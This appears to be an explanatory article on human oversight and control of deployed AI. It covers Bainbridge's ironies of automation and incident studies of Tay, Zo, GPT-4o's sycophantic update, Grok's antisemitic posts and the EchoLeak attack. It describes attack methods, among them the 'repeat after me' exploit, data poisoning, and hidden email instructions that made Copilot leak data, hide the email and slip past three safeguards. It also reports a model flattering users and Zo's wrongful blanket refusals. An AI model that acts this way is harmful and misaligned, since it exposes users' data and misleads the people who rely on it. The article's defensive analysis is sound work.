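# Human control of deployed AI systems in high-stakes domains: preventing manipulation and ensuring override

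## What controlling a deployed AI system involves

Human control of a deployed AI system is the ability of the people responsible for it to keep it doing what they intend, and to correct or stop it when it does something else. Most research on the subject uses the narrower term "human oversight". In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law require it. Control in the wider sense also includes the work engineers do beforehand to make intervention unnecessary, and the repair work afterwards.

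A deployed system is an AI or automated system in real use, whose outputs or actions affect people outside its developer's tests, such as the chatbot that answers questions on a bank's website. A high-stakes domain is a field in which a wrong output can damage someone's health, deprive them of liberty or lose them a great deal of money, as when hospital software suggests a dose for a child. Manipulation means getting a system to act against its operator's intent through what people tell it, show it or teach it, as when a customer talks a shop's AI assistant into a discount that the shop never offered. An override is a person's decision that replaces or cancels one of the system's outputs or actions, such as a driver's decision to ignore the satnav and stay on the main road. A kill switch immediately stops a whole system or cuts its access to the outside, like the red button at the foot of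 an escalator. Unlike an override, which leaves the rest of the system running, a kill switch also ends any useful work the system was doing.

### Three ways to lose control

Outsiders may steer the system through its inputs. Users made the chatbot Tay abusive within 16 hours. This can happen without any malfunction, since the system responds to its inputs much as its builders designed it to. People can also manipulate visual inputs, such as the road markings and signs that a self-driving car relies on. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that somebody can tamper with these.

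A system can also malfunction without an adversary. The same briefing describes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. Software that doesn't learn can malfunction too, as when an automated system at the trading firm Knight Capital ran out of control for 45 minutes.

In other cases the responsible people cannot or do not act. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisors had the formal power to change a classification, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade its use for fear of scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against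 welfare claims and issued debt notices based on the discrepancies. Its staff had the power and the understanding to overrule the system, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees passed them on without proper review.

The same incident can involve more than one of these failures, and fixing one may not fix the others. A filter against hostile messages would not have helped the Polish job seekers. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can itself become a target for attackers.

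### The approaches, in the order in which they take effect

1. Limits on what the system may do. Before the system runs, its operator settles which files, accounts and sums of money it can touch. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* treats such advance limits as a kind of oversight in their own right for agents, meaning AI systems that take a series of actions with software tools.
2. Screening of what the system takes in. Filters remove or flag suspicious material before the system processes it.
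3. Monitoring. People, automatic alarms or both watch what the system does for signs of trouble.
4. Human approval. The system proposes an action and waits for a person to allow it.
5. Override. A person cancels or replaces one output and lets the rest stand.
6. Stopping. A person uses a kill switch, or a circuit breaker (a rule that halts activity automatically when it crosses a preset threshold) does the job unaided.
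7. Recovery. Staff restore the files, reverse the payments, tell the people affected and look for the cause.

The order is approximate, because monitoring continues throughout and an operator may override an output before or after it takes effect. The timing of approval does matter, however. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that if an agent has already done something irreversible before asking for approval, "the interaction is notification rather than control". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly has agents stop for approval before they delete files, send emails or buy things, but generally lets them read files and search the web without asking.

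Operators usually combine several approaches. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that writes medication instructions for patients after a consultation. Automatic checks compare the text with the structured record of the drug, its dose and its timing. If they conflict, a human reviews the text before any patient sees it. Over weeks, supervisors track how often this happens and adjust the thresholds. Jerry and colleagues have built the pipeline but report no user study, so it is not yet known whether the checks flag the instructions that people would misread.

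The later approaches depend heavily on someone being alert and able to act at the right moment, which is a reason to do as much as possible early. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design fault and should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the risk.

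*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the earliest of these steps, in which the person in charge must write down the rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. The other approaches remain necessary because nobody can write a rule for a situation they have not imagined.

### What delay costs

When a system does harm at a fairly steady rate, a simple formula gives the size of the loss:

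loss ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) + cost of undoing what was done

The three times correspond roughly to the cycle in which Gaube and colleagues describe oversight: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's refund agent starts paying $2,000 a minute to customers who aren't owed refunds. Staff take 20 minutes to notice, 10 minutes to agree that this is a fault rather than a rise in legitimate refunds, and 1 minute to cut the agent's access to payments. In those 31 minutes, the agent pays out $62,000. Trying to recover the money costs another $15,000, for a total of $77,000.

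A kill switch that works twice as fast would save the shop $1,000. An alarm that cuts detection time from 20 minutes to 2 would save $36,000. Capping refunds at $500 a minute would save $46,500 even if nobody reacted faster, and would probably reduce the clean-up bill too. The ranking would change with other numbers, but stopping is often the quickest of the three steps, and when it is, a faster kill switch saves little.

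The formula has limits. Harm may accelerate as one error causes others. Some harm happens all at once. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the loss is complete before anyone can detect it, so only the approaches that work beforehand can help. Some harm cannot be undone at any price. The formula also assumes that stopping a system has no drawbacks, which is false for many systems.

An organisation can use such a formula only if it knows its own times, and few of the usual signs of oversight show them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues for measuring detection, the quality and speed of interventions, the load on the overseer and whether recovery succeeds, since an approval button alone is weak evidence of oversight. The EDPS checklist also covers whether the organisation measures its operators' average reaction time and records every override.

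### What an overseer needs

What an overseer needs can be summarized as information, understanding, authority, time and motivation. Gaube and colleagues divide these differently. They name three preconditions for monitoring. The relevant signs must reach the overseer ("information availability"), and the overseer must notice them ("information detection") and read them correctly ("information interpretation"). Intervention has two more preconditions. "Oversight capability" combines authority, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation and coordination with colleagues. "Intervention feasibility" means that a suitable action exists in the circumstances, given its time, effort, cost and risk of error. The framework therefore places authority and motivation together under oversight capability, and it accounts for time in two ways, since information can arrive late and an intervention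 can take too long.

The framework builds on work by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power (a real ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. They warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Self-control has no obvious place among the five items, but it should have one. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, who had the authority to brake, was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators faulted both her distraction and a design that did too little to keep her engaged.

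Organisations can easily overlook overseers' motivation because they tend to assume it. The EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system that either was or was not built to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers may also let a bad output stand if they must file a report after each override and expect to have trouble justifying it. One way to address this, included in the EDPS checklist, is a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the entire system on suspicion of a systemic fault without risk of reprisal.

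### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system may not act until a person approves, so the person can catch an error before it causes any loss. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches, and the person can intervene only after it has acted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first arrangement the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when too many requests arrive. The second keeps the system fast but relies on the person staying alert, and attention fades. The book adds a third position, over the loop, where people set objectives and review overall results, and so learn late of harm to any one person. It recommends combining the three according to the stakes and keeping individual approval for high-value actions or vulnerable people.

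The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the person's responses serve as training data. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that lawyers often mistake a person's presence in the chain of decision for oversight, and that the oversight required by Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has a different structure. The difference matters in practice because a clerk whose signature completes a decision is not necessarily able to correct the system that prepared it.

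### Safe states and the ironies of automation

The refund agent is simple to stop, since customers can wait a day for their money. Other systems need a safe state, a condition they can be put into so that stopping them does no further harm. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that nobody should build the plant.

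Two of Gaube and colleagues' worked cases show what a safe state can look like. Many air traffic control organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. People with type 1 diabetes who use an automated insulin pump can suspend the automation and return to manual dosing. Stopping insulin altogether would be dangerous, so the safe state is manual dosing, and its safety depends on the patient's skill.

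Bainbridge's argument centres on this dependence on skill. She wrote that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not think how to automate, which are the hard ones. The operator gets no practice at the easy tasks, and physical skills and working knowledge decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. In the plants Bainbridge described, manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person called to an emergency has no time to do this. An emergency also calls for more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the process.

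Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a source on which very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if an organisation installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is hard to say on what grounds the human should reject the computer's decisions.

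Bainbridge suggested modest remedies, such as having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, though no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen. She also said automatic systems should fail obviously rather than compensate for a growing fault until it is beyond control. She thought staging extra computer failures to keep operators awake was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. The EDPS checklist now recommends a similar practice, regularly testing operators with anomalies and measuring their responses, provided the tests do not impair their performance or affect the public. The two positions are compatible if operators know that drills take place and learn afterwards which alarms were drills, but the risk that they will lose trust in the system is real.

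Bainbridge was writing about conventional automation, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that her irony also applies to AI agents. They call the evidence for this "emerging", and some of it consists of software developers' own accounts of losing touch with code they are supposed to review. One reason to expect the problem to be worse with AI is that a plant operator can compare a temperature with its target value, whereas a long text or program written by an AI model often has no single correct version for comparison. Bainbridge ended more hopefully, observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and a safe state that holds for hours gives the overseer that kind of time.

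## Tay, a chatbot that users made abusive within 16 hours

Microsoft could have shut Tay down safely at any moment, because it was a chatbot built for entertainment and nobody relied on it for medicine or money. Tay began publishing racist and sexist abuse within hours of its launch in March 2016, but it stayed online for about 16 hours in total.

### From launch to accidental return

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and several messaging apps. Microsoft's research division and Bing search team had built the chatbot to talk like a flippant 19-year-old American, for an audience aged 18 to 24. The company had some reason to expect a smooth start, because XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had run in China since 2014, had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. People often turned to XiaoIce when they had lost a job or had a broken heart, according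 to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, apologised for Tay's tweets in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee, quoted at length in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), wrote that the developers had implemented "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not specify.

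Users soon had Tay praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft's staff began deleting the worst tweets, but that was not enough, and they took the chatbot offline just under 16 hours after launch. By then it had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). That is an average of about 100 a minute, far more than a few people can read and delete by hand.

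Tay came back a week later by mistake. Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* that on 30 March the account posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, swamping the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The episode lasted 15 minutes, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy*, and some people who tried to unfollow the account received still more tweets until they blocked it. NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* quotes a Microsoft representative as saying that Tay had been "inadvertently activated" during testing. The account went private and stopped posting.

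After Microsoft switched Tay off, it left the system under test able to post to the live account, so a single mistake brought the chatbot back without anyone manipulating it. The mistake would have done no harm if staff had withdrawn the system's permission to post or tested it on a private account. A kill switch should therefore cut a system's external access as well as halt the program, and restoring that access should take a separate, deliberate step.

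### Repeating and learning

Tay's abusive tweets reached the public in two ways, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

The simpler way was to tell Tay "repeat after me". Walker (2016) reported the day after the launch that a user who did this could have it post any words at all. This works without the system learning anything, because the user writes the tweet and the chatbot publishes it under its own name. Microsoft engineers later confirmed, in advice on the security of machine learning, that attackers had used the function.

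It is less clear where the function came from. *Repeat After Me*, a security blogger's post on flyingpenguin, relays an analysis by Russell Thomas, a doctoral student. He concluded that Tay used ALICE, an open-source library of scripted chat rules, or something like it, and that the developers had failed to remove an old rule. Thomas worked from outside Microsoft, which has published nothing that would confirm or refute his conclusion. If he was right, many of the notorious tweets came from a scripted rule rather than machine learning.

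Tay also produced abuse that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied "It was made up". When the MIT Technology Review reporter teased Tay on launch day about its taste in music, it replied with a remark about Taylor Swift and rape. Such abuse is well documented, but the usual explanation, that hostile users had taught Tay to talk like this, is a reasonable inference rather than an established fact.

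One of Tay's developers at Microsoft had told BuzzFeed that the chatbot became smarter the more people talked to it, and a company statement in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) linked the bad replies to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Microsoft later worked with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, on a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems. The catalogue's *Case Studies Page* lists Tay as a case of data poisoning, or corrupting the material a system learns from. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the catalogue, so the entry may rest on inside knowledge, but the only sources it lists are Lee's apology and a magazine article. A later MITRE version, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, adds that the repeated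 phrases themselves skewed Tay's data and that the abuse then surfaced in conversations with innocent users, but it includes no logs or measurements to support this.

At least two other explanations fit the same tweets. Tay's original training data may already have contained abuse, as MIT Technology Review assumed, or the chatbot may have mirrored the tone of whatever thread it was in, with no lasting change to the system. The right repair depends on the cause. If users had corrupted what Tay retained, Microsoft could have restored a copy from before the launch. That would not have helped if the abuse was in the original data, and if Tay was only mirroring its surroundings, the restored copy would have become abusive again in the next hostile thread. The reporter's exchange on the first day is perhaps slight evidence that the abuse was in the original data, since users had had little time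 to teach Tay anything. It would be weaker evidence if Tay absorbed new material at once, as Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* says it did.

### Which controls would have helped

Removing the repeat function would have closed the simpler route entirely, with the loss of only a minor entertainment feature. It might also have slowed the learning, if MITRE is right that repeated phrases fed back into Tay's data.

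Screening the output covers both routes, because a filter checks the tweet however it arose. Azeem Azhar, an AI specialist quoted in Fortune (2016), thought that a blacklist of terms would not have been hard to create, and Fortune reported that Microsoft had apparently put no automatic filter on racist labels and common swear words. This seems to conflict with Lee's "a lot of filtering". The most likely explanation is that Microsoft filtered the controversies its staff had thought of. Tay gave canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, and had rules to deflect talk of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. A word list would also miss "It was made up", which contains no offensive word and is offensive only as an answer to that question. Preventing such a reply requires either a filter that checks the question and answer together or a chatbot that refuses the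 topic.

Azhar also suggested that people could have moderated Tay's replies for the first few days, even if that made it slower. At Tay's actual pace of 100 tweets a minute, this would have kept about 17 moderators busy if each tweet took ten seconds to review. In practice, Microsoft would have had to admit fewer users or let Tay answer less often.

Developers can protect what a system retains by having somebody review what users say before the system learns from it. Moderation and filters on replies do not provide this protection. Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot hosting company Pandorabots, told Quartz that its bots may remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor has to approve anything that a bot is to retain for everyone. She said that organised groups from the message board 4chan had tried several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and failed.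 The claim comes from the company itself, but the mechanism is sound because review gives people time to notice an attack before the bot learns from it. However, the bot can learn only as fast as its supervisors read. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* now tells developers to assume that somebody has compromised their training data, and to be able to detect malicious entries and recover from them. Recovery requires a record of where each entry came from and a clean copy of the data to restore.

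Developers can also limit how much any one group of users contributes. Suppose 1,000 hostile users send a chatbot 50 messages each, while 20,000 ordinary users send two each. The hostile users are under 5% of the people but send 56% of the messages. If the system learns from only two messages per account, their share falls to just under 5%. But if each hostile user opens ten accounts, it rises to a third. The cap works only as well as the checks on who can open an account, and it doesn't stop a user from getting the chatbot to repeat abusive text, which takes only one message.

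In a staged release, the developer admits a small group first and widens access as it finds and fixes problems. This limits the damage from faults of every kind, but it depends on the early users resembling the later ones. Tay's user studies and XiaoIce's years of use did not provide good evidence of how Tay would fare among people determined to break it. Invited testers should therefore include some people who are trying to break the system. Staging also fails once the developer loses control of access. OpenAI planned to release its language model GPT-2 in increasing sizes, but two researchers replicated the largest version and published it before OpenAI had released its own.

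The last control is to decide in advance when to stop. Each ten-minute delay in stopping Tay allowed roughly another 1,000 tweets. Staff could have agreed before the launch to read 100 tweets from each ten-minute period and make the account private as soon as they found five abusive ones. They would then not have had to argue about whether the abuse was bad enough to act on while Tay kept tweeting. A rule like this gives pranksters an easy way to take the service down, which is a minor problem for an entertainment chatbot but a serious one if people depend on the service. The Microsoft engineers who wrote about the attack on Tay advised companies to prepare a response plan before they need it.

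### Zo and the cost of blunt filters

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016 and controlled access more carefully. ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay* and eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* reported that people had to request an invitation and that Zo at first talked to them only on the messaging app Kik. Private chats also limited the audience for a bad reply to one person, rather than everyone who could see a tweet. Zo later spread to other services, including Twitter. The other large change was that Zo refused to discuss religion, politics and a range of related subjects. Users found Zo harder to provoke than Tay.

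Particular words triggered Zo's refusals regardless of context, so the chatbot also refused a lot of harmless conversation. The writer for Quartz tested Zo for more than a year. When she typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When she said she got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also brushed off her remark that a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but it readily chatted about church on Sunday.

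Microsoft told Quartz that it was using "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation", but declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" drew a negative response. Shortly after the enquiry, Zo's reactions to some terms softened, though it still eventually left conversations that mentioned Jews or Arabs. The filter had turned away a bullied Muslim teenager, yet it did not stop Zo from insulting her religion. In 2017 Entrepreneur reported that Zo had called the Qur'an "very violent" in one exchange, and Microsoft said it had corrected the errors.

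After a public scandal, a company may easily overlook wrongful refusals, because abusive tweets make headlines while users who are refused simply give up. Unless someone counts wrongful refusals as carefully as abusive replies, the company's figures will improve with every topic it blocks, even when blocking causes more wrongful refusals.

### A model trained to please

Users can still influence an AI system that learns from them, even without trolls. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

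OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' ratings entered the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal sometimes rewarded agreement. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

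A modest change in weighting can change which answer scores higher. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' feedback counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Above about 29%, training pushes the model towards flattery even though no individual user has asked for it.

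Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a staged release to a small number of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". One reason the update passed the trial is probably that OpenAI judged such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used in training, and a model that has learned to please people will do well on those ratings.

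OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults, and paying users got the old version back last, on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The rollback took up a sizeable part of an episode that lasted about five days, so the quick change to the system prompt seems sensible, since it reduced the harm in the meantime. OpenAI could restore the earlier version only because it still had it in working order.

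In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would give more to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned an early trial for volunteers and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. That last commitment matters most, because testers' impressions had been right when the measurements were wrong. It will also be the hardest to keep, because it means delaying a product whose measurements all look fine.

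### Grok and the posts it answered

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people on the social network X. In July 2025 it published antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored obsolete instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, as long as Tay had been, before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

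To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. They singled out three passages, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A chatbot following those instructions will tend to answer an extremist thread with an extremist reply. On this account, users influenced Grok through the posts it was reading at that moment, and nothing they wrote needed to enter its training. The posts did not have to contain commands either, unlike in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions for the system to follow.

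xAI's timeline also gives an idea of where the hours went. The company said that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so at least three hours or so passed between noticing and switching off.

The obsolete instructions may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line is not one of the three that xAI later blamed, but the company removed it on the evening of 8 July, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. xAI also maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk, however, wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix the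 behaviour through the system prompt and that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). In The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), the Stanford law professor Nate Persily asked whether masses of users had prodded Grok into this or flawed instructions had produced it. By xAI's own account, both played a part, and the instructions made the prodding much easier.

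xAI said it had removed the obsolete code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. It had also announced a measure to block hate speech before Grok posts. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* and thought that a real repair would probably require retraining the model. Publishing the prompts has at least one clear benefit, since it was the public log of changes that let reporters see the line xAI had deleted. The deletion did not end the adjustments. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the rollback as temporary, with new instructions following on 11 July.

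Within days the incident affected the next model, Grok 4. Willison noted on 15 July that people who asked Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got a bad answer, because it had no surname, searched the web for one and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompts again.

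## EchoLeak and hidden instructions to AI assistants

In early 2025, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the researchers who found it named EchoLeak, could have let an outsider steal a company's confidential documents by sending one email to an employee who used Copilot. Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs that searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. The employee would not have had to click on anything. The attacker would not even have had to talk to the assistant, as Tay's users did to corrupt that chatbot, and only needed to leave text where Copilot would later read it.

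### Why a model cannot reliably tell an order from a document

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from a user's own attempts to override the developer's rules. The US standards agency NIST also calls it agent hijacking.

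Prompt injection works because of how an assistant processes its input. The software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any relevant emails or web pages into one long text. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) and adds it to the text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing in this process distinguishes data from instructions. His example is a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the model may obey.

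Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form field meant for something like a name. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent. A developer can write "the following email is only data" above an email, but the model processes that warning as more text and may not follow it.

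The distinction also depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks an assistant to "do the things on Anna's list" wants it to follow instructions in a document. A model that ignored every instruction it found in a document would be safe from injection, but it couldn't do this task.

David C therefore prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher privileges. The damage an injection can do depends on the model's privileges, so an attacker can do much less with a model that can only write a summary than with one that can send money.

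### EchoLeak, from discovery to repair

Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, built a working demonstration and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker's email contained instructions written to look like routine business. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot could retrieve that email along with the company's own documents. The instructions then led Copilot to include confidential details in its answer, formatted so that the employee's software sent them to an outside server when it displayed the answer. The attacker also instructed Copilot not to mention the email. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

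The attacker could have obtained anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee. Field Effect, a security company, says this included chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. An attack on an employee with wider access could therefore have exposed more data.

Microsoft used a classifier to look for injected instructions, a filter to remove links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule to limit which outside sites the answers could contact. Each safeguard would have stopped a crude attack, but the researchers bypassed all three.

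Nobody appears to have been harmed. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported no evidence of malicious use, and Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* (Windows Central). Microsoft was responsible for the flaw, but its records are probably the best evidence available because victims would have had little to report.

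Microsoft made some repairs in the spring and completed the fix in May, about four months after the report. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers did not need to install anything. On 11 June, it published an advisory that rated the flaw critical.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. The "zero-click" qualification matters because an earlier flaw in the same product, described in *Trust No AI* (2024), required the user to click a link. An email could make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in that link. The flaw was found in February 2024 and fixed that July. Willison (2025) wrote that the general pattern had already appeared in a dozen products. Microsoft had fixed one way to get data out of Copilot in 2024, and researchers found another within six months.

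### Training, detection and marking

Developers can train a model to ignore embedded instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses in the company's models. OpenAI then trains new models to withstand the attacks while still completing the user's legitimate task. Without the second requirement, a model could learn to resist attacks by failing to do useful work.

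The training seems to work, though less well against unfamiliar attackers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, GPT-Red's hidden instructions succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra and 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, an 18-fold improvement. On attacks from public competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol, a roughly threefold improvement. The two tests count attempts differently, but that explains only a little of the gap between the two improvements. More likely, a model learns best to resist the kind of attack it has trained against.

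A second defence is to detect suspicious text before it reaches the model. Its main weakness, as EchoLeak shows, is that a request for project files can look the same whether it comes from a colleague or an attacker. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Detection is still useful for monitoring, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and their failed attempts may leave traces, such as blocked tool calls, that staff can investigate.

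The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes Auto Mode, an Anthropic setting in which one layer scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions. In 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these layers and never with them. This is a strong result, but if each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

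Developers can also mark untrusted text so that the model is more likely to treat it as data. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among several layers of defense the company uses. David C. says that even plain tags around an outsider's email can help. Reddy and Gujral believe that a strict separation between trusted and untrusted content could have blocked EchoLeak, and they suggest tags as one way to create it. But tags alone do not ensure strict separation, because the model still reads everything in one stream and may follow the text between them.

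### Removing the dangerous combination

Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft even if the model follows every instruction it reads, but each removal has a drawback.

An assistant with no access to private data cannot leak any, but this restriction only suits tasks such as summarising public websites and would defeat the purpose of Copilot. An assistant that ignores messages from outside the company never processes the attacker's email. Microsoft's repairs reportedly included an option to restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts, though Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information. Blocking the route by which data leaves is often the least disruptive option. *Trust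 No AI* reports that Amazon stopped Amazon Q for Business, a rival assistant, from displaying any links after researchers found that it could leak data through them. Users lose some convenience, but the assistant can still read everything it needs.

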